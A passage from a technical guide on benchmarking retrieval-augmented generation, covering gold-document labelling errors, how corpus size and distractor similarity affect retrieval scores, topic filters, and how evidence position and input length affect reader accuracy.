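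The number of relevant documents that labels miss varies greatly between collections. In *Benchmarking and Enabling Efficient Chinese Medical Retrieval via Asymmetric Encoders* (2026), GPT-4o regraded the top 50 results for each query in two medical collections. The average number of relevant documents rose from 0.81 to 9.11 in one and from 1.42 to 19.94 in the other. Relevance is a looser standard than containing the answer, so many of these documents would not qualify as gold. By contrast, *MRMR* (2025) reports a human check of 120 top-ranked documents from its knowledge tasks, in which 2.5% had been wrongly labelled irrelevant. Its annotators were told to look for similar questions and share labels across those questions, which probably helped.

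Sun and colleagues look for missing evidence before they release a question. They collect results from BM25, a dense retriever and an agent that searches the files with shell commands. Three model judges then sort every document into "required", "valid" (relevant but unnecessary) or "invalid". They drop any question whose gold labels need correcting. This makes the labels cleaner but probably favours questions whose evidence appears in only one place, and real users' questions may not be like that. Sun and colleagues still call the labels "revisable hypotheses" and plan to correct them in later releases.

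A question that combines several facts needs a set of gold documents, and if one is missing, the gold-document ceiling will be too low. Each MuSiQue question links two to four facts and comes with 20 passages. Joren and colleagues had Gemini assess the passages for a sample of 500 questions, and it rated them insufficient for 55.4%. Some of those ratings may be wrong, because long chains of facts are hard to check, but the figure is far too high for testers to assume that supplied passages are complete.

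Writing documents for the purpose removes some of the doubt about which ones are gold. Sun and colleagues spread the facts for some questions across groups of 4 to 10 documents, so they knew the intended set in advance. For other questions, several sets would each be enough, so no single list of gold documents is right. The labels should record which documents are required and which can replace one another, because a later step must distinguish finding some of the evidence from finding all of it.

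**Outdated versions.** A document can support an answer that was correct when the document was written but no longer is. *Toward Robust RALMs* (Park and Lee, 2024) gives an example in which the question is how many countries belong to OPEC, the oil exporters' group. One retrieved text gives 14 as of May 2017, and another gives 15 as of June 2018. The reference answer is 14, so the model's answer of 15 was marked wrong even though it came from the newer text. Adding a date to the question leaves only one correct answer and makes the other version a distractor.

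Someone who writes a question with a document open can easily leave out details that other people would need. For example, "How much did receivables fall during the year?", written from Amcor's annual report, names neither the company nor the year, so a retriever can't identify the right report in a collection of filings from many companies. The reader model can still answer the question in the gold-document test, so the whole loss in the full-corpus test looks like a retrieval error.

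Short trivia questions can have the same flaw. TriviaQA includes a question about what a "Scotch bonnet" is, with chili pepper as the expected answer. A model that had retrieved a text about the sea snail of the same name answered "sea snail", and Park and Lee list this among the wrong answers. A simple check is to show each question to someone who hasn't seen the document and ask whether it has only one reasonable answer.

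### The 14.6% result for a 7-billion-parameter model

Errors of this kind could change how we should interpret a result in Sanchit Pandey's *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*. For each question Qwen2.5-7B had failed closed-book, Pandey gave the model an "oracle" passage containing the answer. The model then gave an exactly matching answer to only 14.6% of these questions. Pandey concludes that the main obstacle for small models is using retrieved text rather than finding it.

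The passages are the weakest part of the evidence. Pandey sampled about 2% of English Wikipedia by article title, split it into 500,000 passages of 100 words, and searched them for the answer strings of 1,000 questions, finding matches for 756. But a random 2% of articles should include the source article for only about 20 of the questions. Other articles repeat some of the same facts, but they are unlikely to do so for three quarters of the questions.

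Many of the matches are therefore probably passages that mention the answer for some other reason. For example, the answer to a question about which country the Jutland Peninsula is in would be Denmark, but thousands of passages that mention Denmark have nothing to do with Jutland. Half the questions came from HotpotQA, which often requires facts from two articles, and the sample would rarely contain both.

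Pandey acknowledges that some matches may be incidental and reports that leaving out the lowest-scoring 15% of passages changed the results by at most one point. That check would not reveal whether most of the other 85% were also unsuitable. The 87% precision of string matching in Joren and colleagues' test does not show that Pandey's passages are suitable either, because the texts in that test were already closely related to the questions.

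Scoring explains a smaller part. Exact match counts an answer as correct only if it is identical to the reference, ignoring case, punctuation and articles. It rejects a full sentence saying that the Eiffel Tower was built between 1887 and 1889 when the reference is "1889". Accepting such answers raises the score from 14.6% to about 21%.

Refusals made up 24% of the 7B model's failures. They count as errors, but a refusal is correct if the passage doesn't answer the question. For example, when asked who wrote the music for *The Phantom of the Opera*, a 3B model replied that it couldn't tell from the context. That reply was reasonable if the passage named Andrew Lloyd Webber without mentioning the show.

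Refusal rates also depend heavily on the model. Park and Lee found that when the documents contained the answer string, Gemma 7B called 28.59% of questions unanswerable, while Llama 2 did so for 0.7%. Some of Gemma's refusals may have been correct, since these labels also came from string matching.

The published percentages can be used to put a limit on the combined effect of scoring and refusals. For the 7B model, they correspond to 590 unknown and 166 known questions, with 573 failures, of which about 137 were refusals. If every refusal concerned an unknown question and was justified, leaving those questions out and accepting the wordier answers gives about 124 right out of 453, or 27%, so most of the shortfall remains.

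Bad passages could account for the rest. If 30% of the passages were sufficient to answer their questions, a reader that answered 70% of those questions and no others would score 21%. A much worse reader would get the same score if every passage were sufficient. Pandey's finding that most wrong answers had little in common with the passage doesn't distinguish these two cases, because irrelevant passages would produce it too. In the Trento study, a LLaMA model with 1 billion parameters averaged 60 with the gold page, which suggests that small models can read better than this. However, that study's scoring was more lenient, and the model had already scored 30 without documents. Reading a hundred of Pandey's passages would be a much better way to tell whether the passages or the reader caused the low score than these comparisons.

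### The net benefit of retrieval

The split between known and unknown questions lets Pandey estimate the overall effect of adding documents:

net change = (share unknown × change on unknown) + (share known × change on known)

For the 7B model with ordinary dense retrieval, accuracy rose by 8.0 points on unknown questions and fell by 51.2 on known ones:

(0.815 × 8.0) − (0.185 × 51.2) = −3.0 points

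With the oracle passages, the gain was larger and the loss smaller:

(0.815 × 14.6) − (0.185 × 41.6) = +4.2 points

These sums use shares from all 1,000 questions but changes from only the 756 with a matching passage. The share of known answers is 22% among the 756 and 18.5% among all 1,000. Using the shares from the 756 gives net changes of −5.0 and +2.2 points, so the signs stay the same but retrieval looks a little worse.

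Pandey probably overstates the losses on known questions, because the same run was used to label the questions and to set the baseline. That makes the known group's score without documents 100% by construction, and the unknown group's 0%. On a fresh run the known group would probably score lower and the unknown group higher. These errors cancel in the net change, which is overall accuracy with documents minus overall accuracy without them. The net figure is therefore more trustworthy than the claim that retrieval destroyed 42% to 51% of the 7B model's correct answers.

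The instruction to answer from the provided context may also have added to the losses. But in a trial with the 3B model on 200 questions, a prompt that allowed the model to use its own knowledge raised accuracy only from 12.0% to 12.5%.

### Two sets of gold documents for the same questions

The choice of gold documents can change the ceiling even when the model and questions stay the same. Kusuma and colleagues built a system around the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model that answers TriviaQA questions or replies "I don't know". It searches the model's own training data, uses a classifier to check whether each document is sufficient to answer the question, and answers from the first one that passes. They then replaced the search with gold documents, taken from TriviaQA or from the training data.

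They scored the system with EM-F1, which rewards exact answers and penalizes both wrong answers and needless refusals. Precision is the share of attempted answers that are right, recall is the share of answerable questions that the system gets right, and EM-F1 is their harmonic mean:

EM-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Documents supplied | EM-F1 | Gain over retrieval |
|---|---|---|
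| Retrieved from the training data | 58.57 | – |
| TriviaQA's gold documents | 60.61 | 2.04 |
| Gold documents from the training data | 68.28 | 9.71 |

With TriviaQA's documents as gold, the search looks nearly perfect. With the training documents, the retrieval gap is almost five times as large.

Kusuma and colleagues suggest that text the model saw in training helps it more than outside text does. They rule out leaked test questions as the explanation because, they write, the training data had been decontaminated. Familiarity may well help, but the two sets of documents were also chosen differently. TriviaQA's creators collected documents automatically and did not check that each one supported the answer. To find gold documents in the training data, Kusuma and colleagues first searched for texts containing both the answer and the main names in the question. They then had Llama 3.1 8B judge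 whether each text was sufficient to reach the reference answer. If no text passed, they repeated the check on the ten closest matches from a dense search.

The model's judgements agreed with human ones 82.8% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 89.5% of the time, so these labels also contain errors. But they had passed a check that TriviaQA's labels had not. The system's classifier and answering model had also been trained on documents from the same collection, which could give those documents a further advantage.

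Running the same Llama check on TriviaQA's documents would help separate these explanations. If the difference persisted on questions where both documents passed the check, familiarity would become a more likely explanation. If it mostly disappeared, better labels would be the main cause. Until then, the 7.67-point difference is best treated as the combined effect of all three.

### Auditing the labels

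A small audit can show how much of the reading loss comes from bad labels or bad scoring. The tester draws perhaps 100 failures at random from the gold-document test and reads the question, passage, reference answer and model's answer for each. A failure counts as a reading error only if the question is clear on its own, the passage supports the reference answer, the reference answer is correct, and the model's answer differs from it in meaning.

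Suppose a reader gets 700 of 1,000 questions right, and an audit of 100 of its 300 failures finds 20 with bad labels and 15 with correct answers that the scoring rule rejected. Labelling and scoring errors then account for about 35% of the failures, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 26% to 44%. This is equivalent to about 8 to 13 of the 30 points of reading loss.

The audit should include some questions the model answered correctly, because a model can answer from memory even when the passage is useless. If the tester removes questions with bad labels only where the model failed, the ceiling will rise artificially. The tester should also remove these questions from every test, so that all the scores refer to the same set of questions.

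A language model can extend the audit to more questions once someone has checked its judgements. Kochergin and Konovalov gave their model judges search results from unrelated conversations on the same subject, which should almost never contain the answer. One 14-billion-parameter model accepted none of 858 such lists and another accepted 4.1%, but four smaller models accepted between 7% and 31%. Kochergin and Konovalov also had a model from another family label 250 lists without showing it which retriever had produced them or the benchmark's labels. Human auditors should work without that information too, since knowing that a passage is "gold" makes it easier to see support that isn't there.

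## Building the pools: topic restriction and corpus size

After checking the questions and labels, a tester also has to choose the other documents in each pool carefully, because their number and their resemblance to the gold document both affect the score. A gold document is much easier to find among ten unrelated pages than among ten thousand similar ones.

### Coverage and competition

A larger collection both helps and hurts retrieval. It contains answers to more questions, but also more documents that can outrank the right one.

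In *Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore*, Shao, He and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of corpus size using MassiveDS, their collection of 1.4 trillion tokens of web pages, books, scientific papers and code. They made smaller versions by keeping each document with a fixed probability, starting at 1%, and gave the language model the top three results. Accuracy on TriviaQA and Natural Questions rose steadily as the collection grew. On TriviaQA, Llama 2 7B scored 64.1% without documents, 72.6% with Wikipedia alone and 77.0% with the full collection.

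Random sampling discards evidence as readily as anything else. If m documents state a fact and each survives with probability p, the chance that at least one of them survives is:

1 − (1 − p)^m

A 1% sample has a 1% chance of including a fact stated in only one document and a 63% chance of including a fact stated in 100 documents. The rise in accuracy therefore reflects the gain from better coverage minus any accuracy lost to the extra competition.

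On Natural Questions, competition from the extra text in a larger corpus did little net harm. The annotators took the answers from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, and one of the smaller collections was that same copy, so its coverage was already complete. Llama 2 7B scored 34.6% with both that collection and the full MassiveDS, which has more than 45 times as much text. This may be because the retriever mostly kept choosing encyclopedia and web pages for these questions. Near-duplicates were more of a problem. When Shao and colleagues left them in, accuracy levelled off sooner, presumably because copies of one page took up several of the three places.

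To measure competition alone, a tester keeps every gold document in every pool and changes only the rest.

### How random distractors change a rank

Suppose a retriever ranks the gold document at position r among N documents, so r − 1 of the other N − 1 score higher. The tester builds a smaller pool of n documents by keeping the gold document and drawing n − 1 others at random. The number of higher-scoring documents in the draw follows the hypergeometric distribution, which also gives the number of aces in a hand of cards. Its mean is:

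expected documents above the gold one = (r − 1)(n − 1) / (N − 1)

If the gold document ranks 51st of 10,001 and the smaller pool contains it plus 100 random documents, an average of 50 × 100 / 10,000, or 0.5, documents in that pool will score higher than it does. A system that passes the top five results to the reader misses the gold document in the full collection. In the small pool, the system misses it only if the 100 random documents include at least five of the 50 that score higher, which happens in fewer than one in 5,000 draws.

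A document ranked around 470th in the full collection of 10,001 would still have about a 50% chance of reaching the top five in a random pool of 101. The top k places in a random pool of n documents correspond to roughly the top k × N / n places in a full collection of N. Recall@5 in the pool is close to recall@500 in the full collection, so it is a poor guide to whether a working system would give the reader the document.

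A tester with the full ranking can calculate these results without building the small pools. Shao and colleagues saved computing time in a similar way. They searched the whole collection once, kept the 1,000 best documents for each question, and simulated smaller collections by randomly deleting documents from that list.

The formula holds only if the order of any two documents doesn't depend on the rest of the pool. Dense retrieval meets this condition if the search is exact, because each score depends only on the question and one document. If the retriever ranks chunks but the tester draws whole documents, the formula's average still holds for competing chunks from other documents, but individual draws vary more because one long document can add hundreds of competing chunks.

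### Why BM25 is different

BM25 breaks the condition because it gives rarer words more weight, and changing the pool changes which words are rare. In simplified form, a word's weight is ln(N/n), where N is the number of documents in the pool and n is the number that contain the word.

Suppose 50 filings in a pool of 100 contain "Amcor" and 20 contain "receivables". The weights are 0.7 and 1.6, so a filing that contains only "receivables" outranks one that contains only "Amcor". In the full collection of 10,000 filings, 60 contain "Amcor" and 4,000 contain "receivables", so the weights are 5.1 and 0.9 and the order reverses. The length correction also changes, because it depends on the pool's average document length. A tester can restore the condition by calculating the word weights and average length once, on the full collection, and using them for every pool.

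Adding documents can even improve BM25's results. In *BrowseComp-Plus*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) assembled 100,195 web pages for 830 questions that usually take many searches to answer. They then added general educational web pages, bringing the total to 9,771,311. They call this a roughly tenfold increase, but the counts give a factor of 97.5. The table shows the share of labelled evidence documents each retriever found.

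| Retriever | Recall@5, original | Recall@5, expanded | Recall@1,000, original | Recall@1,000, expanded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 1.2% | 2.2% | 13.6% | 19.4% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B (dense) | 14.5% | 11.6% | 76.7% | 64.2% |
| ReasonIR-8B (dense) | 12.2% | 8.6% | 73.9% | 56.3% |

Chen and colleagues suggest that the larger collection gave BM25 better estimates of how rare each word is. This is plausible. To build the original collection, they had a model split each question into about seven simpler searches and added pages that Google returned for them, so words from the questions were probably unusually common. The general web pages in the larger collection would have made those words rare again.

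Answer accuracy changed in the same direction. With Qwen3-32B as the search agent, it rose from 3.5% to 5.4% using BM25 and fell from 10.4% to 7.1% using the dense Qwen3 retriever.

The dense retrievers' losses are small for such a large expansion. If the new pages had been as hard to reject as the old ones, a document ranked second among 100,000 would typically have dropped a hundred places or more, so most of the new pages must have been easy to reject. The measured losses may also be too large, because any new page that contained useful evidence was unlabeled and counted as a miss.

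Other expansions of this collection gave different results. *A New Role for Relevance* (2026) describes one that reached a million documents by adding long educational articles. A search agent that used BM25 fell from 77% to 69%, and the best new agent fell from 84% to 79%. The researchers suspect that long articles contain more accidental word matches. By contrast, an agent in *From Delivery to Stateful Exploration* (2026) stayed between 70% and 74% as the collection grew from about 100,000 to 800,000 documents. That test used only 100 questions, so it could easily have missed a decline of a few points.

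### A company archive that grows 450-fold

In July 2026, Wang, Xu and colleagues reported in *BM25 Wins at Scale* a controlled test of competition using the records of Redwood Inference, the fictional company from EnterpriseRAG-Bench. They built 28 collections, ranging from 1,144 to 511,959 documents. Each contains all the documents in the previous one, plus about a quarter more.

Every collection uses the same 500 questions, and even the smallest includes all 722 gold documents. It also includes 326 "traps", which are about the right subject but give the wrong version, date or decision, and 99 "lures" for questions that have no answer in the archive.

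BM25 and dense retrieval each passed five chunks to the same reader, Qwen3.6-27B. The third system was an agent that used the same model without an index. It could list folders, search files for an exact string and open them, using at most 80 model calls per question. An answer earns credit for the required facts it contains only if a model judge finds the answer correct.

| Documents | BM25 | Dense retrieval | File-searching agent |
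|---|---|---|---|
| 1,144 | 74.7 | 58.1 | 77.4 |
| 2,254 | 71.4 | 55.7 | 75.4 |
| 6,980 | 70.1 | 51.0 | 69.9 |
| 21,614 | 64.9 | 44.2 | 62.6 |
| 42,587 | 61.2 | 40.7 | 58.9 |
| 131,876 | 55.2 | 36.0 | 50.9 |
| 511,959 | 50.5 | 29.9 | 30.7 |

BM25 lost 24 points overall, or about 2.7 for each doubling of the archive. The new documents came from the same company and used much of the same vocabulary, unlike the general web pages added to BrowseComp-Plus.

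Dense retrieval lost 28 points, but it already trailed BM25 by 17 points in the smallest collection, compared with 21 in the largest. The embedding model had only 0.6 billion parameters. On the original BrowseComp-Plus collection, it found 6.2% of the evidence documents in its top five results, while the 8-billion-parameter version found 14.5%, so a stronger embedding model might have narrowed the gap.

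BM25 also benefits when questions repeat exact names and codes from the documents. Wang and colleagues tested this by rewording about 150 questions. In the smallest collection, BM25 still led dense retrieval on these questions, 63.9 to 51.8. They tried the reworded questions only in collections of 1,144 and 2,254 documents, so the results don't show how BM25 would do with them at full scale.

The design does not hold the distractors entirely fixed. To find them, Wang and colleagues took BM25's top ten results from the full archive. The dense model could add only documents from BM25's top 200, or its top 1,000 for unanswerable questions. The smallest collection was therefore more likely to contain BM25's strongest competitors to the correct document than the dense model's, many of which probably entered only as the collection grew.

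A check on 90 questions supports this. When the dense model searched the full archive directly, its top ten results shared an average of only 1.2 documents with the candidates it had proposed under the restriction. So some of dense retrieval's decline probably comes from harder distractors rather than from the number of documents. The archive also contains outdated near-copies of documents, and the larger collections include more of them.

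The agent's score fell furthest because it found the right documents less often. On a sample of 150 questions at full corpus size, it found at least one gold document for 39% of those with a search to assess, compared with 72% for BM25. When each found one, the agent scored 85.9 and BM25 scored 73.8. The agent's string search returned at most 30 matching files, without ranking them by relevance. That limit may allow every match in a small archive but only a small share of the matches in one 450 times larger.

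Wang and colleagues then replaced the agent's file tools with a BM25 search and a tool for reading the results. On the full archive, the agent's score on the same sample rose from 36.9 to 69.4, compared with 54.8 for BM25 alone. It also needed about 6 model calls per question instead of 36. The model could use the evidence well but needed a ranked search of the whole archive to find it.

### The best system can change with size

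In the Redwood test, the agent led in the smallest collections, but BM25 led once collections reached about 10 million tokens, or roughly 9,000 documents. A tester who used only 2,000 documents would have picked the wrong system for an archive of half a million.

Levy, Shlomov and Choshen (2026), in *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, found a similar reversal between two more closely related pipelines. Their testing framework, LASAGNA, measured retrieval with nDCG@10, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when relevant documents are nearer the top of the first ten results. Standard is the simpler pipeline, while Balanced keeps more chunks, splits documents at several levels and merges related pieces after retrieval. Standard scored higher at 5,000 and 15,000 documents, but Balanced scored higher from 25,000 upwards, and by 13.7% in relative terms at 200,000.

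Only the difference at 200,000 documents is well supported. Levy and colleagues say their results at 25,000 and 100,000 point the same way but lack statistical power. They did three runs at each size with the same distractors, so the runs don't show whether another random set would have moved the crossover. The retrieval test also used only 93 questions.

Levy and colleagues separately measured faithfulness, the extent to which the retrieved text supports the answer. As the collection grew, faithfulness for the three pipelines aimed at quality peaked at 50,000 documents, dipped at 100,000 and rose again at 200,000. They suggest that added documents sometimes contained the same information as the gold ones. If so, coverage was still increasing even though every labelled gold document had been there from the start. Checking a sample of the new top-ranked documents for unlabelled evidence would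 show how often this happens.

Some retrievers keep much more of their ranking quality than others as the corpus grows. *FormBench* (2026), a test built on formulation patents, increased the number of distractor passages from about 23,000 to 749,000. nDCG@10 fell from 0.341 to 0.063 for the embedding model Voyage-3.5 and from 0.497 to 0.235 for OpenAI's large model. A Qwen3 model fine-tuned on the subject kept more of its score, falling from 0.746 to 0.512. Formulation patents resemble one another, so matching the general subject helps little in a large pool, and the retriever has to detect small differences.

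A system can also keep most of its score because the score was low to begin with. In *M-RAG*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2026) searched short descriptions written by a language model instead of chunks of the original text. They tested this on NarrativeQA, a set of questions about long stories, with a pool that grew from the gold document alone to the full set. F1, a measure of word overlap with the reference answer, fell from 0.151 to 0.134, so the system kept 88.8% of its score. With ordinary fixed-size chunks, F1 fell from 0.131 to 0.072, or 54.7% of its starting value.

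Adding documents to the pool clearly hurt the new method less. But both scores were already very low when the pool held only the gold document. The system still had to find the right passage in a long story and answer from it, and those steps lowered the scores far more than the added documents did.

### Separating size from similarity

A topic-restricted pool keeps the documents most like the gold one, while a random pool of the same size usually loses most of them. In the earlier example, the gold document ranked 51st. Suppose that 40 of the 50 documents above it are about the same company. In a pool of 101 documents about that company, including all 40, the gold document would rank 41st. In a random pool of 101 that includes the gold document, an average of 0.5 documents would rank above it. A top-five search would miss the gold document in the first pool and almost certainly find it in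 the second.

Crossing two pool sizes with two kinds of distractor separates these effects. The tester builds four pools, each containing the gold document:

| | Random distractors | Same-topic distractors |
|---|---|---|
| Small pool | 99 pages from any company's filings | 99 pages from packaging companies' filings |
| Large pool | 9,999 pages from any company's filings | 9,999 pages from packaging companies' filings |

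The small pool in each column should be a random part of the large one, so that only size changes. Suppose that enlarging the pool lowers recall@5 from 98% to 85% among random pages, a drop of 13 points, and from 80% to 45% among packaging companies' pages, a drop of 35. A tester who had only the 98% and 45% results couldn't tell how much of the 53-point drop came from size. The Trento study's pools have the same problem.

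When a topic has too few documents for the large same-topic pool, the tester can use a broader topic, such as all manufacturers, or make both large pools smaller. Filling the pool with unrelated pages would mix the two kinds of distractor again.

Published studies mostly vary one factor at a time. Subedi, Abdelaty and Sheshappanavar (2026), in *When More Documents Hurt RAG*, varied corpus size using the archive of the Wyoming Department of Transportation. They kept 16 gold documents for 32 questions and added others at random until the pool reached 1,128 documents. Recall@10 fell from 100% to 75%, and the share of the top ten chunks that came from gold documents fell from 83% to 28%.

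Random documents from one department's archive are still closer to the questions than random web pages would be. Document counts can also be misleading, since traffic and crash reports make up only 22 of the 1,128 documents but supply 35% of the chunks in the department's own index. A tester should report the pool's size in chunks as well as documents.

*SPECTRA* (2026) varied similarity in a computer-generated collection by changing how much text from other topics each document contained. BM25's nDCG@10 was 0.999 with 2% of such text and 0.990 with 12%, but fell to 0.838 with 24% and 0.434 with 36%. The typical number of relevant documents per question hardly changed, so growth in that number can't explain the fall. A test that uses only mildly similar distractors could easily fail to show such a drop.

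HotpotQA, the 2018 set of questions that link two facts, has two retrieval settings. In the distractor setting, each question comes with its two gold paragraphs and eight similar ones chosen by a word-matching search. In the full-Wikipedia setting, the system searches the opening paragraphs of millions of articles. The distractor setting is a small pool with hard distractors, so it differs from the full-Wikipedia setting in both the number of documents and their average difficulty.

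*When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path* (2026) tests the effect of pool size alone on 143 HotpotQA questions. The researchers placed each gold passage among random others and increased the pool from 10 passages to 2,489. Recall@10 fell from 100% to 55%, but the 100% was guaranteed because the top ten of ten passages must include the gold one. Recall@1, which is more informative, fell from 69% to 27%.

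For the 55% of questions whose gold passage was in the top ten of the full pool, the rank formula implies that this passage should almost always have come first among ten random ones. Since the gold passage came first for 69% of questions overall, it must have done so only about a third of the time for the other 45%. That corresponds to a typical rank of around 290th out of 2,489, far outside the top ten.

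Two features of the test probably contributed. The passage containing the answer to a HotpotQA question often covers only the second of the two linked facts, so it may have little in common with the question. The researchers also labelled the gold passages by string matching, so some may not have been evidence for the answer.

### Filters that use the answer's label

FinanceBench made another early comparison in 2023, between a separate index for each filing and one index shared by all filings. Searching only the correct filing is realistic if the user has already opened it or if the question makes clear which one to search. Otherwise, the test gives the system information it wouldn't normally have.

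A deployed filter can use anything available before the answer is known, such as the words of the question, the date or the user's department. The question about Amcor's 2020 receivables names the company and the year, so a program could select the right report. A filter that uses the gold document's label always selects the right pool, even when nothing in the question identifies it. Its score shows how much a perfect choice of topic could add, but doesn't predict how well a working system would do.

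Real filters make mistakes, and a strict filter that picks the wrong pool usually removes the evidence. If the retriever finds the gold document for 80% of questions in the full collection and 90% in the correct pool, the filter must choose the correct pool at least 80/90, or about 89%, of the time to match a search of the full collection. This assumes that the wrong pool never contains the evidence and that the filter's mistakes are unrelated to how hard the evidence is to find.

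Subedi and colleagues observed this trade-off in the Wyoming system. When a language model chose one category of documents to search, the share of the top ten results from the correct category rose from 77% to 85%. But recall fell from 93% to 86%, and the share of correct answers barely changed, from 25.5% to 24.1%. On a mixture of nine public collections, a different strict filter reduced correct answers much more, from 78.2% to 56.4%.

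Subedi and colleagues recommend a softer filter. It compares the question's vector with the average vector of each category, searches the closest categories, and merges those results with a search of the whole collection. Choosing the wrong category lowers the evidence in the results but doesn't exclude it. On the nine-collection mixture, this filter raised the share of correct answers to 82.7%, although the judge rated the answers as less well supported by the retrieved text than before. On the Wyoming questions, it made almost no difference to correctness.

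Choosing the wrong source can also lower accuracy when the sources are very broad. Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *RAG in the Wild*, split MassiveDS into its sources and tested GPT-4o on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Compared with answering without retrieved documents, accuracy was 35% higher with all sources and 24% higher with Wikipedia alone, but 25% lower with only the medical papers in PubMed.

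Xu and colleagues also had three Qwen3 models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, choose the source for questions from two broad multiple-choice tests. The models' choices often gave lower accuracy than searching everything, and occasionally lower accuracy than using no documents. These models are now old, and a current one might choose better, but a tester should measure that rather than assume it.

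The clearest test runs both kinds of filter on the same questions with the same retriever and reader. Suppose accuracy is 60% with the full collection, 66% with a filter that sees only the question, and 72% with a filter that uses the gold label. Perfect topic selection would then add 12 points, and the question-only filter gains 6 of them. Better search of the full collection might recover some of the other 6 without a better filter.

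## Running the gold-document test and checking that it is a ceiling

The smallest pool holds only the gold document, so the retriever has nothing to search for. The score depends not only on the reader but also on the amount of text supplied, the position of the evidence, the prompt and the scoring rule. In one test described below, changing only the prompt lowered a model's score by 27 points.

### Whole document or passage

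A gold document can be a single clause or a regulation of more than 100 pages. If the reader is given only the passage with the evidence, it doesn't have to search the document and usually scores higher. But if the passage depends on a definition or table elsewhere in the document, supplying the passage alone leaves out part of the evidence.

Banerjee and colleagues asked five language models questions about research papers, giving them either eleven complete papers, including the right one, or the three paragraphs from those papers that a retriever had ranked highest. On the 38 questions that the right paper could answer, all five models did better with complete papers. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, averaged 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1 with complete papers, against 0.57 with the better of two paragraph layouts.

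The retriever sometimes missed the evidence, so this doesn't show that complete papers are easier to read than the right paragraphs. In a larger test, the researchers searched about 280 papers and added each paper's title to its paragraphs before indexing them. Adding the titles raised the share of questions with all their evidence in the top ten from 43.5% to 61.0%, but complete papers still gave better answers. Banerjee and colleagues attribute the remaining difference to the context that isolated paragraphs lack, but missing evidence on the other 39% of questions could also explain it. A cleaner comparison would give the reader the gold paragraphs in one run and the whole gold paper in another, without a retriever.

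The main gold-document score should use the same unit of text as the retriever. If the system passes the model chunks of 1,024 tokens, the gold text should be the chunks that contain the evidence. Comparing this score with a second one that uses the whole document measures how much accuracy the model loses when it has to find the evidence itself.

### Gold alone or among distractors

The test with the gold text alone estimates how well the reader would do if the search returned only the evidence. Adding distractors estimates how well it would do if the search always found the evidence but still returned k results. A system that always passes ten chunks to the reader is unlikely to reach the first score just by improving recall.

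Both scores are worth reporting. The distractors should come from the retriever's own top results, because random pages are too easy to dismiss.

### Position in the input

When the input contains several documents, the tester has to decide where to put the gold one. According to *Lost in the Middle, and In-Between* (2024), *Lost in the Middle* (2023) moved the document containing the answer to different places among distractors and found that accuracy was highest when it was near the start or the end and lowest when it was in the middle. The models included GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude 1.3, according to *Self-Describing Structured Data with Dual-Layer Guidance* (2026).

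Later models don't all follow that curve. *HELMET* (2024), which tested inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, found that models generally did best when the evidence was near the end of the input. In long inputs, they often did better with evidence in the middle than at the start. Some models that read images still do better when the evidence comes early. In *BERAG* (2026), Qwen3-VL did much better when the gold document was among the first four of 20.

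On simple questions, the strongest text models now have little trouble finding a fact wherever it appears in the input. Banerjee and colleagues hid a sentence at four depths in book text of 10,000 to 1 million characters. For example, one sentence says that a character has been vegan for years, and the question asks who can't eat fish-based meals. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, both since superseded, answered all 240 of these questions correctly. Other recent models did worse on long inputs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell to 56% at 700,000 characters, and GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, fell to 50% at 1 million.

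A harder version of the question asks who can't eat brandade, so the model also has to know that brandade contains fish. GPT-5 scored at least 87.5% at every length. GLM-5.2 scored 62.5% at 10,000 characters and 25% at 1 million. There were only 16 cases at each length, but a drop of that size is unlikely to be due to chance.

A tester can check for position effects by placing the gold document first, in the middle and last, while keeping the distractors and their order fixed. *Lost at the End* (2026) used this kind of control for questions about images. The average over positions is the fairest single score, and the range shows how much a reranker could gain by moving the evidence.

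### Input length

Gold and retrieved inputs often differ in length, so the retrieval gap can include an effect of length. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tried to isolate this effect. They split short problems that models usually solve into evidence and a question. They put the evidence first, the question last, and up to 30,000 tokens of filler between them.

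The four tasks were adding three numbers from a list of 50 variables, solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K), answering multiple-choice questions (MMLU) and writing short programs (HumanEval). In a separate run, the researchers asked two small open-weight models to recite the evidence and question, and counted a success only if every token was right. With 30,000 tokens of essays as filler, Llama 3.1 8B recited 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems perfectly, about as many as without filler, but its accuracy on those problems was 24.2% lower.

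Essays may distract a model, so Du and colleagues repeated the test with blank spaces as filler. For the two small models, they also masked the filler, so that the model could attend only to the evidence and the question. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, with 30,000 tokens of filler.

| Model | Filler | Adding numbers | GSM8K | MMLU | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
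| Llama 3.1 8B | Masked | −50.0 | −19.6 | −21.1 | −50.0 |
| Mistral 7B | Masked | −34.0 | −15.1 | −11.8 | −7.9 |
| GPT-4o | Blank | 0.0 | −7.0 | −1.0 | −3.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 | Blank | 0.0 | +6.2 | −3.9 | −1.8 |

Mistral's accuracy on GSM8K fell by about 15 points with masked filler, 30 with blanks and 35 with a slightly shorter run of essays. Though the comparison is rough, most of this model's loss occurred without any meaningful text to distract it.

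Du and colleagues conclude that input length alone hurts performance, even with perfect retrieval. Their evidence is strong for the small models, but it doesn't fully separate length from distance, because masked filler still puts 30,000 positions between the evidence and the question. In another test, they moved the evidence next to the question and put the blanks before both. Accuracy still fell by up to 20% for Llama and 17% for Mistral, but the models could attend to the blanks. Perfect recitation in one run also doesn't prove that the model used the evidence when it answered in another.

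The larger models' losses were mostly small, but one Anthropic Claude model dropped from 82.2% to 14.6% on MMLU. Guessing among four options would score about 25%, so the model was probably declining to answer or replying in a form the scoring didn't accept. The paper gives an example of a similar failure. After 25,000 blanks, a model correctly worked out that a variable equalled 100, then wrote that it didn't have the value and couldn't finish the sum.

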